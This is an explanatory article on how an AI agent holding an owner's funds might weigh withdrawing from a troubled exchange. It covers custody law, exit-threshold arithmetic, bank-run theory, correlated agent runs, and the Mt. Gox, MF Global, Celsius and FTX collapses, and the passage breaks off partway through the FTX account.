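# How AI agents holding users' money should respond when a platform shows signs of distress

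## An AI agent, its owner's money and a platform in trouble

In finance, an AI agent is software that can trade, pay or move money for a person or firm (its owner) without asking for approval at every step. The money usually sits on a platform, meaning an exchange, broker, lender or bank that holds it and owes it to the owner. Platforms sometimes fail, but more often they have a brief problem and recover. In the first hours, a customer may have no good way to tell which is happening.

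Suppose an agent manages $50,000 on a cryptocurrency exchange. $40,000 is in coins and dollars with no debt against them, and the other $10,000 backs a position that the agent bought partly with money borrowed from the exchange. At two in the morning, the exchange suspends this kind of trading, called margin trading. A routine $3,000 payout to the owner's bank, which normally takes minutes, is already six hours late. The exchange's status page mentions maintenance. The owner is asleep until seven.

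Agents in this position already exist. Trading bots have acted alone within fixed limits for years (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025, *The Next Wave Arrives*). The same survey, written for the nonprofit FinRegLab, describes a newer kind of agent that would watch a household's balances and upcoming bills and transfer money accordingly. In June 2026 the American exchange Coinbase launched a service that lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money (Riley, 2026, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*). Products differ a good deal in how much they let an agent do alone.

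### What the owner holds

The account page shows coins and dollars, but what the owner usually has is a claim against the exchange for that amount, which is worth what the exchange can pay. Lawyers distinguish a right against a person or company (*in personam*) from a right in a particular thing or pool of things (*in rem*). *Crypto-asset Taxonomy for Investors and Regulators* (2026) applies this distinction to crypto-assets and treats it as essential for assessing how an insolvency would affect the holder.

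When Celsius, a crypto lender, filed for bankruptcy protection in July 2022, it had about 600,000 accounts in its interest-paying "Earn" programme, holding roughly $4.2 billion in coins. Customers argued that they owned the coins. Judge Martin Glenn of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York ruled in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Ownership of Earn Account Assets* that Celsius did, because the terms of use granted it "all right and title" to whatever customers deposited. Celsius could lend, pledge or sell the coins, and it had no duty to keep a matching amount on hand. The ruling made the customers unsecured creditors, who are last in line behind higher-priority debts, according to Cyprus Mail (2023).

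Early versions of the Celsius terms did not spell out the transfer of title, but the court still bound customers who had joined under them, because they had clicked to accept a later version in order to keep using the service. Nearly all Earn account holders (99.86 percent) had accepted version six or later. An agent that clicks through a routine update could therefore change what its owner holds, if courts treat the agent's click as the owner's consent. Quick and colleagues list the power of agents to give consent among the unsettled legal points. An agent can at least read the terms that apply to its owner's account, which few customers do. The ruling covered only the Earn accounts, and Celsius had other programmes with other terms. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2023) stressed in its account of the decision that title depends on the precise terms and circumstances in each case.

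An ordinary exchange account is often safer than an Earn account, though how much safer is not always clear. Coinbase (2025) stated in a quarterly filing that it does not use customers' crypto as collateral without their consent, and that in certain jurisdictions it must hold liquid assets at least equal to the cash it owes customers. Those practices make a shortfall less likely, but they do not determine who would own the coins in a bankruptcy. Fortune (2022) reported that Coinbase, which then held $256 billion for customers, had warned in a quarterly earnings report that a court might treat those customers as "general unsecured creditors".

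There are safer arrangements, but each has drawbacks. In self-custody, the owner keeps the private key, the secret code that authorises a transfer, and doesn't rely on a platform. But an owner who loses the key loses the coins permanently, according to *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The bulletin also advises customers of third-party custodians to ask whether the custodian lends out deposited coins or pools them with other people's.

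Segregation means that the platform holds customers' property apart from its own. Under a US rule summarised by freewritings.law (2025), brokers must promptly obtain and keep possession or control of securities that customers have fully paid for, and of any margin securities beyond those that back a customer's loan. Customers who borrow lose this protection for the securities that back their loans. Some exchanges now put custody and broking in separate companies. In Abu Dhabi, one licensed Binance company handles clearing and custody and another acts as broker-dealer, according to the financial centre ADGM.

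Insured bank deposits are the easiest case. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation guarantees them up to a limit, a protection that Celsius customers lacked, as Daily Dot pointed out. If the $50,000 were in an insured American bank account, a late payout would be a nuisance, but the bank's solvency would hardly matter to the owner. In the example, however, the owner has an uninsured claim on an exchange.

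### Four conditions that look alike

A late payout and a suspended service are consistent with at least four different states of affairs inside the exchange.

The exchange may be insolvent, meaning it owes more than its assets are worth. Suppose it owes customers $1 billion and has $800 million in assets. If a court closed it and shared the assets equally, each customer would get 80 cents on the dollar, before legal costs and probably after a long delay. The missing 20 percent is the loss given failure. An insolvent exchange can keep paying on time as long as withdrawal requests stay below its available cash, so prompt payment the week before is weak evidence that it is solvent.

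A platform in trouble may be illiquid, meaning it can't pay now although its assets exceed its debts. For example, an exchange might owe $1 billion and have $1.05 billion in assets, with $900 million out on three-month loans and $150 million available. If customers ask for $200 million tonight, some will have to wait, but all will be paid in full once the loans are repaid. If the exchange instead rushes to sell the loans at a 10 percent discount, it will have $810 million plus $150 million, or $960 million, against debts of $1 billion, and trying to pay will have made it insolvent. Customers know this can happen, so each has a reason to withdraw before the others do. A rush of withdrawals for this reason is called a run.

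Or the exchange may have all the money but a broken payment system. A faulty software release or an outage at a partner bank can delay payouts for hours. On 10 November 2026 a smaller crypto company, Lnfi Network, paused withdrawals for maintenance on its withdrawal process and promised to return pending requests to users' balances on the platform. It gave no timetable and did not explain the cause, according to EconoTimes' *Lnfi Network Pauses Withdrawals, Says Pending Funds Will Be Credited* (2026). A company would write such a notice whether it had a software bug or was short of money, so a customer can't tell which from the text alone.

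The remaining possibility is theft. An exchange under attack has good reason to stop all withdrawals, because some of them may be the thief's. BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto exchange Bitget pauses withdrawals after US$350 million stolen in hack* (2026) reports that Bitget did so in September 2026 after losing about $351.6 million, while telling customers that their funds were safe. A theft can also make an exchange insolvent. An exchange with $500 million of its own capital can absorb a loss the size of Bitget's and stay solvent, but one with $100 million cannot.

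When Binance, the largest exchange by daily trading volume, froze deposits and withdrawals, its announcement that night mentioned only a potential security issue, as Combs (2026) reported on 30 October in *Binance investigating potential security issue, freezes deposits and withdrawals*. That description would have fit either a minor problem or a loss too large for any exchange to cover. The cause turned out to be a theft of $6.34 billion, which the FBI attributed to North Korea, and Binance later reopened withdrawals, according to Gulf News' *Binance resumes withdrawals after $6.34 billion crypto hack* (2026).

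The value of a withdrawal request depends on the platform's condition. If an exchange is insolvent but still paying, a request may save most of the balance. If it has already frozen payouts, a request achieves nothing, and if the trouble is a software bug, the owner pays the fees for no benefit.

### Why an exchange suspends margin trading

In margin trading, a customer borrows from the platform to buy a larger position than their own money would cover. In the example, the owner's $10,000 and a $20,000 loan bought $30,000 of bitcoin. If bitcoin falls 10 percent, the position loses $3,000, which is 30 percent of the owner's stake. To protect its loan, the exchange requires the stake to stay above a set fraction of the position and automatically sells the position if it does not. With a minimum of 10 percent, the forced sale comes after a fall of about 26 percent. If the price falls by more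 than a third before the exchange manages to sell, the proceeds won't cover the $20,000 loan, and the exchange could lose the difference.

That exposure gives a healthy exchange a reason to suspend margin trading when prices are moving violently. So does a faulty price feed, because forced sales at wrong prices would wipe out customers who had done nothing wrong. But an exchange that is running short of money will also stop lending early, because margin loans come from its own funds or other customers' deposits. One that has just been robbed may halt everything while it counts what is left. All four conditions can therefore produce the notice that appeared at two in the morning. Statistics on past cases are needed to judge how far such a notice should raise the estimated chance of failure.

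The agent's options also depend on what the exchange has suspended. If it has only stopped making new loans, the agent can still sell the bitcoin and repay the loan. If it has also locked existing positions, the owner remains exposed to the price of bitcoin, on a position three times the size of their stake, until the exchange lifts the lock.

### What the agent can do

The agent has more choices than staying or leaving. The first six rows of the table list them from mildest to strongest, and the last three do not fit on that scale.

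| Action | Effect | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop adding money | The claim on the exchange stops growing | Yes, at any time |
| Cancel open orders | No trades go through at strange prices | Mostly; a new order may get a worse price |
| Cut borrowed positions | Repays the loan and ends the risk of a forced sale | Only at the new price, and only if margin lending resumes |
| Send a small test withdrawal | Shows whether a small payment gets out | Yes, less the fee |
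| Withdraw part | Shrinks the claim | Yes, less fees, if the exchange still accepts deposits |
| Withdraw everything | Ends the claim, and usually the trading strategy | The same, though old positions may cost more to rebuild |
| Swap into another asset on the same exchange | Changes what the exchange owes | Yes, at the new price and with fees |
| Wait | Leaves the whole claim in place | No; withdrawals may close in the meantime |
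| Ask the owner | Hands over the decision, with the facts | No; the hours until the reply are gone |

Some of these do less than they appear to. Selling the borrowed position removes the exposure to bitcoin but leaves the owner with the same net claim of $50,000, since $20,000 of the $30,000 from the sale repays the loan. Swapping coins for dollars on the exchange may be sensible if the coins are falling, but the same company owes the dollars.

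An agent that withdraws money needs somewhere to send it. US law generally requires customers to take an active part in verifying their identity when they open a financial account, as Quick and colleagues note, so an agent probably cannot open a new bank account without the owner and has to use one that the owner set up earlier. Sending coins to the owner's own wallet avoids this problem but brings the risks of self-custody. For example, nobody can reverse a blockchain transfer sent to the wrong address. The agent also may not be able to return the money after a false alarm (a warning sign at a platform that goes on to pay everyone in full), because an exchange may suspend deposits as well as withdrawals, as Binance did in October.

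A court can sometimes reverse a withdrawal even when the agent can't. If the exchange goes bankrupt, its bankruptcy estate may try to recover payments that customers received shortly before the filing, a process called clawback. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that the Celsius ruling met one of the conditions for recovering withdrawals made in the 90 days before the filing, although other obstacles remained.

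The agent can also combine several of these steps. Within a minute it could stop a scheduled deposit, cancel its orders, send $50 to the owner's bank as a test and leave the owner a message. The hard choice is whether to make the large withdrawal.

### Three questions for the evidence

The agent can read the notice, the terms of use, other customers' complaints and whatever the exchange publishes about its assets much faster than its owner could. But reading faster will not help it judge whether the exchange is solvent if the decisive facts are in the exchange's private accounts.

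Staying at an exchange that fails costs the owner the loss given failure, which is $10,000 of the $50,000 on the figures above. Leaving a sound exchange means paying fees and perhaps taxes, perhaps missing trades, and taking on the risks of wherever the money goes next. Comparing these losses gives an exit threshold, the probability of failure above which leaving is cheaper on average. Leaving can also harm other customers. Quick and colleagues report a worry that large numbers of agents reacting to doubts about one bank could worsen an episode like the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank.

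The owner can settle some decisions in advance through a mandate, the standing instructions on what the agent may do without asking. The agent should escalate the rest, which means handing the decision to the owner with the facts needed to make it. Where that line falls matters a great deal to the owner, who will probably bear the loss from a bad decision. The American laws that limit consumers' liability for unauthorised card payments and bank transfers generally do not cover transactions by someone the consumer has authorised to act, and many of the people Quick and colleagues interviewed would treat an AI agent's errors in the same way. Whether the law on electronic transfers covers crypto at all is unsettled. But if the agent escalates too often, such as by sending a two o'clock message about every late payout, the owner will start to mute its messages.

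## When leaving early pays, in theory

### One customer alone

Suppose at first that other customers' choices do not matter. The agent has an estimate of p, the probability that the platform will fail. If it fails with the money still there, the owner loses a share L of the balance, the loss given failure. Staying therefore costs p × L on average. Leaving costs a share c of the balance, whether or not the platform turns out to be sound. On average the owner does better if the agent leaves whenever

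p × L > c, which is the same as p > c / L.

The fraction c / L is the exit threshold.

Suppose a failure would cost the owner of the $50,000 account 60 percent of it, or $30,000. (The 20 percent loss in the earlier example assumed a mild shortfall.) If leaving costs $200 in fees, or 0.4 percent of the balance, the threshold is 0.4 / 60, or about 0.67 percent. If the agent must first close positions at a poor price and loses $2,500, or 5 percent, the threshold is about 8.3 percent. An agent that puts the chance of failure at 3 percent should leave in the first case and stay in the second.

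A threshold of 0.67 percent is one chance in 150. An agent that leaves at that level of risk will be wrong 149 times out of 150, but its policy is still right, because 150 exits at $200 each cost the same $30,000 as one failure. An owner who sees only the false alarms may well conclude that the agent is broken. Probably no agent can tell a risk of 0.3 percent from one of 1 percent, so when leaving costs so little, a serious doubt about the platform is probably enough reason to leave.

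The agent can decide separately about each part of the account. In the example, $40,000 has no debt against it, and moving it costs $200, or 0.5 percent, which gives a risk threshold of 0.83 percent. The other $10,000 backs a $30,000 bitcoin position. Closing that position at a price 5 percent too low would cost $1,500, or 15 percent of the owner's stake, which gives a threshold of 25 percent. At an estimated risk of 3 percent, the agent should move the $40,000 and leave the $10,000 where it is, unless it has another reason to close the position.

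Banks estimate their own losses in nearly the same way, as the probability of default times the loss given default times the amount exposed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts this formula to harm caused by AI agents and warns that the factors tend to get worse together. The same can happen with p and L. Suppose the exchange has either had a minor fault, with a 1 percent chance of failure and a 20 percent loss if it fails, or suffered a large theft, with a 19 percent chance of failure and a 60 percent loss. If the two are equally likely, the average p is 10 percent and the average L is 40 percent, and multiplying them gives an expected loss of 4 percent. The true figure is 5.8 percent, because the larger loss comes with the likelier failure. If leaving costs 5 percent, an agent that multiplied the averages would stay when it should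 leave. L has to be the average loss in the cases where the platform fails.

The rule also treats a $30,000 loss as 150 times as bad as a $200 one, and for many owners it is worse than that. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) models a cautious person by giving wealth w the value 1 − 1/w, so each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. If the account is everything the owner has, that formula lowers the 8.3 percent threshold to about 3.5 percent. For an owner with a million dollars elsewhere, the simple rule is close enough.

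### When the money may not get out

A withdrawal request can fail, and it is most likely to fail at a platform that is going under. Let s be the chance that the money gets out, and stays out, if the platform is about to fail. (A clawback counts as not staying out.) Leaving then saves only p × s × L. The money also has to go somewhere, and the new place has an expected loss of its own, r. The threshold becomes

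p > (c + r) / (s × L).

Suppose the agent sends the money to another exchange with a 0.5 percent chance of failing and the same 60 percent loss, so that r is 0.3 percent, and that a withdrawal from a failing platform has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. The threshold with $200 in fees rises from 0.67 percent to 2.3 percent, and the threshold with $2,500 in trading losses rises from 8.3 percent to almost 18 percent. These figures are slightly too high, because a failed withdrawal doesn't expose the owner to the new exchange. Sending the money to an insured bank account would bring r close to zero.

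If s is very low, selling positions to withdraw the proceeds makes no sense. With s at 5 percent and a 5 percent cost of selling, the formula gives a threshold above 100 percent, so even certain failure would not justify selling for that purpose. This suggests that the agent should first try to withdraw the coins it can move cheaply, and close positions only once it has seen a withdrawal go through. It has to act quickly, because s may fall by the minute, including while it waits for the owner.

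So far we have treated p as a fact about the platform that the agent tries to estimate from warning signs. But a platform can fail because its customers leave, and then p depends partly on what the other customers and their agents are about to do.

### How a sound bank can fail

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard account of this problem. In its model, a bank can fail even when its assets are good.

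Diamond later gave a version with small numbers. A hundred customers each deposit $1. The bank invests the $100 in a project that doubles the money by next year but returns only the original amount if sold early. Twenty-five customers will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Customers who dislike risk want some insurance against being among the 25, so the bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and a share of what is left, about $1.81, to anyone who waits.

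If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out $32. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, and each of the other 75 gets $1.81. That is more than the $1.28 they would have got by withdrawing early, so they are right to wait.

Now suppose that all 100 try to withdraw. They ask for $128, but the bank can raise only $100, so it pays 78 of them and has nothing left for the rest. Anyone who waited instead would also get nothing. A customer who expects this should join the queue, since a good chance of getting $1.28 is better than certainly getting nothing. "All who can wait do so" and "all leave" are both equilibria, meaning that in each case nobody gains by being the only one to act differently.

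*Bank Runs*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the payoffs for cases in between:

| Share of customers withdrawing early | Payment to each who leaves | Payment to each who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.28 | $1.81 |
| 50% | $1.28 | $1.44 |
| 56.25% | $1.28 | $1.28 |
| 75% | $1.28 | $0.32 |
| 100% | $1.00 on average | nothing |

The tipping point is 56.25 percent. A customer who expects fewer than that to leave should stay, and one who expects more should go.

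Almost anything can move expectations past the tipping point if everyone sees it and knows that the others have seen it. Diamond and Dybvig list a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a gloomy government forecast and even sunspots. In Diamond's example, a newspaper reports that a bank is doing badly, and readers who know that the story is wrong withdraw because they expect other readers to believe it. An agent could therefore check a rumour, find it false and still be right to withdraw, so a better analysis of the platform's accounts may not settle whether to leave.

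How far this applies to an exchange depends on what it does with deposits. Diamond and Dybvig show that customers have no reason to run if the early payment is no more than the assets would fetch in an early sale, although such a bank also provides no insurance against needing money early. An exchange that really keeps every customer's coins and can return them at once meets this condition. A lender like Celsius, which promised access to coins it had lent out, was exposed to a run.

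New platforms face the same choice. *AgentBank* (Xiang et al., 2026) proposes a bank for AI agents that pools many owners' money and lets the operator decide how much to hold in reserve. The paper estimates that this design needs 52 to 77 percent less idle money than giving each agent its own wallet. But the pool becomes open to runs to the extent that the operator invests the freed money in assets it can't sell quickly at full price.

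In this theory, a freeze on withdrawals can prevent a run. If Diamond's bank commits itself to stop paying after the 25th withdrawal, everyone who waits is sure of $1.81, so nobody has a reason to run. This works perfectly only if the bank knows how many customers will need their money. If 30 do, five of them go without. It also depends on customers trusting the assets. Todd Phillips, who teaches at Georgia State University's business school, warned in an essay for the newsletter Fintech Takes that limits on withdrawals may push other depositors to run. His warning can be right without contradicting the theory, because a limit is reassuring at a bank that everyone knows to be solvent, but when solvency is in doubt, the prospect of a freeze lowers tomorrow's s and gives the agent a reason to leave today.

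### From two outcomes to one cutoff

A theory with two possible outcomes is not much use to an agent that needs a number for p. Later economists got rid of one of the outcomes by adding the small, realistic assumption that customers do not all have exactly the same information.

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, uses a version of this theory that is easy to calculate with. A fund has 50 investors with $1 each, and 30 of them can choose to leave early. Each one who leaves gets $1, but the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to pay them, and those who stay bear the difference. The remaining assets will be worth 2θ per dollar, where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how good the investments are. If θ is below 0.5, staying pays less than $1 even if nobody leaves, so everyone who can leave should. Above about 0.76, staying is better even if all the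 others who can leave do. In between, as in Diamond's bank, each investor who can leave does best by doing what the others do, so they could all stay or all leave.

Suppose each investor sees θ with a small private error. Someone who sees 0.51 would stay if the others did. But many others will have seen figures below 0.50 and are certain to leave, and their departure makes 0.51 too low to be worth staying for. An investor who sees 0.52 can work this out, and expects the people at 0.51 to leave as well. The same reasoning applies at each higher figure until the investments are good enough to make up for the expected departures. Similar reasoning works downward from the investors who see very high figures and are certain to stay. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, which is about 0.57 for these numbers under the paper's formula. Investors leave if they see a figure below the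 cutoff and stay if they see one above it.

Between 0.50 and 0.57, then, the fund is good enough to reward everyone for waiting, but they leave anyway. Goldstein and Pauzner, who worked out the theory for banks in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, call such cases panic-based runs. According to *Bank Runs*, the economist Gary Gorton found that runs in the United States tended to follow worsening conditions at banks, and some readers took this as evidence against panic as the cause. But in the cutoff theory, panics happen only at banks that are already fairly weak, so the two explanations predict much the same historical record.

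The agent can assume that the share of other customers who will leave is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and choose the action that is best on average under that assumption. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) shows that, for a broad class of these problems, this simple rule gives the same answer as the whole chain of reasoning when private errors are small.

At Diamond's bank at least 25 percent of customers always leave, so the share who leave runs from 25 to 100 percent. On a plain average over that range, ignoring dislike of risk, staying pays about $0.89 and leaving about $1.24. The customer should therefore leave, even though the project is certain to double the bank's money if nobody runs. If the bank had promised early leavers $1.05 instead of $1.28, staying would pay about $1.60 on average and leaving about $1.05. This illustrates Goldstein and Pauzner's general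 theorem that a bank suffers runs in a wider range of conditions when it promises more to early leavers. A generous promise of instant access, backed by slow loans, is therefore itself a reason for an agent to think less of a platform.

The single cutoff depends on private information remaining important. In a simple investment game, Morris and Shin give the exact condition. Write σ for the typical error in each person's private information and τ for the typical error in what everyone knows in common. There is one outcome for certain only if

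(σ² / τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

When σ is 1, this holds as long as τ is above roughly 0.6. If the common information is more precise than that, there can again be several outcomes. Even when it is less precise, public news changes behaviour more than its content justifies, because each person also learns from it what the others have just learned.

### Agents that leave together

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. In their model, AI worsens the financial system's existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and shortages of cash, because AI systems process information better, draw on common data, act quickly and respond to one another's actions.

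The fund with 30 active investors shows the effect of better information. Suppose private errors are at most 0.05 in either direction. About 72 percent of the active investors leave if the fund's quality is 0.55, and about 22 percent leave if it is 0.60. Now reduce the largest error to 0.01. All of them leave at 0.55, and none leave at 0.60. A small difference in quality now determines whether there is a full run or none, and the weaker fund loses the roughly 28 percent of active investors whose errors had led them to stay and who had helped it survive.

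If every agent uses the same price feed and the same published reserves, little private information remains, and Morris and Shin's condition for a single cutoff may fail. One headline could then start a run on a platform that was safe the day before.

Phillips puts more weight on agents sharing the same underlying models. He imagines the Silicon Valley Bank run, in which uninsured depositors rushed to withdraw $100 billion in two days, with a large share of depositors using agents told to minimise the risk of loss. Each agent would judge its own owner's case, and together they would cause a run. He expects these agents to run on only three or four large language models, so at least a quarter of them would react identically to news. He thinks a bank would become insolvent if a quarter of its depositors left.

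That last step doesn't always hold. At Diamond's bank, if a quarter of the 75 patient customers use the same model and leave, total withdrawals reach about 44 percent. The others would still get about $1.56 by staying, more than the $1.28 for leaving. If half of the patient customers leave, withdrawals reach 62.5 percent and those who stay get only $1.07, so they have reason to leave too. One model used by a quarter of the patient customers would therefore not bring down this bank, but two such models that react alike would. A platform with less ready cash could fail after fewer withdrawals.

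Whether different models would react alike therefore matters, and recent work gives less reason for hope than Phillips, who expects agents built on different code to respond differently. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) attributes correlated errors among language-model agents in financial markets mainly to assumptions the models share, and concludes that using more providers does not address this cause. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) finds, in a model of AI wealth management, that making the automated rules less alike reduces market-wide selling, but spreading clients across providers does not. If ten companies each sell an agent that withdraws when a payout is six hours late, using language models from different suppliers makes little difference.

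Agents might also converge on purpose. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes similarity that agents start with from similarity that arises because they are trying to match one another, and gives reasons to expect AI agents to be good at matching. In a run, this skill helps each agent guess correctly that the others are leaving. Contact between customers can have a similar effect. In the simulation in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), more connections among depositors made runs more likely and faster.

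Fast withdrawals do damage by forcing a platform to sell assets at lower prices. The illiquid exchange described earlier became insolvent because it sold its $900 million of loans in a rush, at a 10 percent discount. If its customers leave gradually and it has two weeks to find buyers at a 2 percent discount, it ends up with $1.032 billion against debts of $1 billion and can pay everyone. A fast agent gets its owner ahead of slower customers, but speed doesn't help customers as a group. If all 100 customers of Diamond's bank have fast agents, the bank still pays only 78.

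### Reasons to expect fewer runs

The evidence that agents think alike is mixed. When Anand and colleagues gave copies of one language model the same description of the fund, the copies formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and in the middle range some left while others stayed. When each copy saw slightly different private information, they again followed a common cutoff rule. This is nearly the reverse of the simple worry that common data makes agents act alike. It offers limited comfort, because at Diamond's bank the departure of half the patient customers is enough to make the rest leave too. Agents that learn by trial and error did worse in the same study and often left funds that were worth staying in.

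Differences in owners' circumstances would also spread departures out, even if every agent had the same p. An agent with idle coins has a threshold below 1 percent, while one with a large borrowed position may have a threshold of 25 percent. But many customers hold only idle coins or cash, which cost almost nothing to move. Their thresholds are similarly low, so modest bad news could make them all leave at once.

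Better information can reduce withdrawals from sound platforms as well as increase them from weak ones. In the fund example, more precise signals stopped 22 percent of active investors from leaving a fund of quality 0.60 by mistake. If most platforms that show warning signs are comfortably sound, agents that read the evidence well would make fewer needless withdrawals than nervous humans do. But more precise signals do not stop withdrawals from funds of quality between 0.50 and 0.57, because investors there judge the fund accurately and leave because they correctly expect others to leave.

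Deposit insurance removes that motive. Diamond and Dybvig prove that, with government insurance financed by a suitable tax, a customer never gains by joining a run, whatever they expect the others to do. L in the exit threshold is then zero, so no probability of failure justifies even a small fee. An agent with an insured balance can ignore rumours about the bank, and its inaction helps to keep the bank open. Cover usually stops at a limit, however, and an owner with twice that amount still has a motive to withdraw the uninsured half. Dybvig told Olin Blog (2017) that complete insurance would be better than the limited American kind, although insurance can also encourage banks to take more risk if regulation is poor.

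Some platforms offer private guarantees, which are weaker than government ones. Diamond and Dybvig point out that a government can raise taxes after the event, while a private insurer can pay only from what it has set aside. Suppose an exchange owes customers $1 billion, is short by $600 million and has a separate $200 million protection fund. The fund reduces the loss given failure from 60 percent to 40 percent. For an owner who can leave for a 0.4 percent fee, that raises the exit threshold from 0.67 percent to 1 percent.

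## Platforms that failed, and what their customers got back

The exit threshold depends on L, the share of the balance lost if the platform fails, and on s, the chance that a withdrawal gets out of a failing platform and stays out. Past collapses give a rough idea of both, and of how long customers had between the first sign that would have justified leaving and when payouts stopped. They had more than seven months at Mt. Gox and six days at FTX.

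### Mt. Gox

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange run by Mark Karpelès, handled most of the world's bitcoin trading in early 2013. In May the US government seized about $5 million from its American accounts. On 20 June Mt. Gox suspended US dollar withdrawals for two weeks, saying it had to improve its systems to cope with growth. On 4 July it announced that withdrawals had resumed, but for the rest of the year many customers waited weeks or months for their dollars.

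Bitcoin withdrawals still worked, so customers who couldn't withdraw dollars could buy bitcoin with them and withdraw that instead. Enough people did this to push the price of bitcoin on Mt. Gox above the price elsewhere, often by about 10 percent. If a bitcoin costs $110 on one exchange and $100 elsewhere, a dollar held on the first exchange is worth about 91 cents.

An agent with idle dollars at Mt. Gox could therefore have left at a cost of about 9 percent. If it expected a failure to cost 80 percent of the balance, leaving made sense once it put the chance of failure above about 11 percent. For an owner who already held bitcoin, leaving cost almost nothing, and the threshold was below 1 percent. It is hard to say whether anyone should have put the chance of failure as high as 11 percent that autumn. The slow dollar withdrawals had an innocent explanation that was partly true. Banks did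 not want Mt. Gox as a customer, and its Japanese bank had restricted its transfers abroad.

On 7 February 2014 Mt. Gox stopped bitcoin withdrawals too. Three days later it blamed transaction malleability, a flaw in the bitcoin software that lets someone change a payment's identifying code before the network confirms it. An exchange that looks for the old code may conclude that the payment failed and send it again. The flaw was real, so an agent checking the explanation would have found it technically sound.

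The price gap now reversed, because customers could no longer withdraw their bitcoin from Mt. Gox. When trading stopped on 24 February, bitcoin was selling there for about $135, roughly a quarter of its price elsewhere. Mt. Gox filed for bankruptcy protection on 28 February and reported that about 850,000 bitcoin were missing, including 750,000 that belonged to customers. In March it found 200,000 of them in an old wallet.

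Customers could not have known how long the coins had been gone. Kim Nilsson, who traced them for the research group WizSec, concluded in 2015 that thieves had taken most of them by mid-2013. US prosecutors later charged two Russian men with stealing about 647,000 bitcoin from the exchange, starting in September 2011. If Nilsson's dates are right, Mt. Gox was already deeply insolvent when the first dollar payouts ran late. It kept paying bitcoin withdrawals for months from its remaining coins and new customers' deposits.

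The Mt. Gox trustee began repaying customers in bitcoin in July 2024, more than ten years after the exchange froze withdrawals. He had about 142,000 bitcoin for customers who had lost about 750,000, or about 19 for every 100 lost. In October 2025 he moved the deadline for finishing the payments to October 2026.

### A breach of segregation at MF Global

Unlike Mt. Gox, a lightly supervised company in a new industry, MF Global was a large American futures broker that was legally required to segregate customers' money from its own. On 24 October 2011 the rating agency Moody's downgraded it, partly because of its large bets on European government debt. The next day it reported a quarterly loss of $191.6 million, and lenders and trading partners began demanding cash. MF Global used customers' segregated money to meet some of those demands. When it filed for bankruptcy on 31 October, customers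 were short by about $1.6 billion, by the trustee's estimate. Some who had asked for wire transfers in the last days instead received cheques that bounced.

An alert customer had about a week to act. The downgrade and the loss were public, but the use of customers' money was not, so a customer who trusted the segregation rules would have had no reason to hurry. The rules did help, because they put customers ahead of the firm's other creditors, and the trustee had repaid customers in full by 2014. Segregation therefore gives an agent good reason to expect a small L, but the owner may still have to do without the money for a couple of years.

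### Celsius

Celsius advertised interest of up to 17 percent a year on coins customers lent it. Starting in September 2021, several American states took action against it for selling these accounts without registration. Neither the advertised rate nor the states' actions showed how soon customers needed to withdraw, and those who stayed through the winter kept collecting interest.

In May 2022 TerraUSD, a coin designed to hold its value at $1, collapsed and caused heavy losses at crypto lenders. Celsius, one of those lenders, assured customers that their funds were safe. On 7 June it wrote in a post titled "Damn the Torpedoes, Full Speed Ahead" that it had the reserves to meet its obligations. On 11 June its chief executive, Alex Mashinsky, challenged a critic on Twitter to name even one person who had trouble withdrawing. Late on Sunday 12 June, Celsius froze all withdrawals.

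Mashinsky's challenge may well have been fair when he made it. Celsius was still paying withdrawals that Saturday, the day before the freeze, and an agent that requested a small test withdrawal would probably have received it.

If the collapse of TerraUSD counts as the first usable sign, customers had about five weeks to withdraw. Specialists also had a clearer sign in Celsius's large holding of stETH, a token representing locked-up ether that holders could not yet redeem. In early June stETH was trading about 5 percent below ether, so Celsius would have taken a loss on any it sold to pay customers. Anyone could follow Celsius's known wallets on the public blockchain. Few retail customers did, but an agent could do so easily.

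Other evidence came out only after the bankruptcy. Shoba Pillay, the court-appointed examiner, reported in January 2023 that Celsius had promised customers $1.36 billion more in interest than it had earned from their deposits. It had also spent at least $558 million buying its own token, CEL, which supported the price. Customers who took CEL's rising price as a sign of market confidence were partly seeing the effect of Celsius spending their own deposits. Mashinsky, who later went to prison for fraud, had withdrawn about $10 million in the weeks before the freeze.

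Celsius filed for bankruptcy on 13 July 2022, owing about $1.2 billion more than its assets were worth. Its repayment plan took effect on 31 January 2024. By August 2025, most Earn customers had received 64.9 percent of the filing-date value of their claims in three rounds of payments. They also received shares in a bitcoin-mining company, valued under the plan at about 15 percent of their claims. The shares did not trade on an exchange when customers received them.

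### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded both FTX, one of the largest exchanges in the world, and Alameda Research, a closely tied trading firm that he largely owned. On 2 November 2022, Ian Allison of CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet. Alameda had $14.6 billion in assets, including $3.66 billion of FTT, a token that FTX itself had created, and another $2.16 billion of FTT pledged as collateral. It owed about $8 billion, much of it in loans.

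A careful reader of the report could infer that much of Alameda's wealth would vanish if people lost faith in FTX. FTT traded too thinly for anyone to sell billions of dollars' worth at the quoted price, and confidence in Alameda and the exchange would fall together. But the report did not show that FTX was insolvent. Alameda's weakness threatened customers only if FTX had lent it their money. Nobody outside could check that, and FTX's terms told customers that their coins belonged to them.

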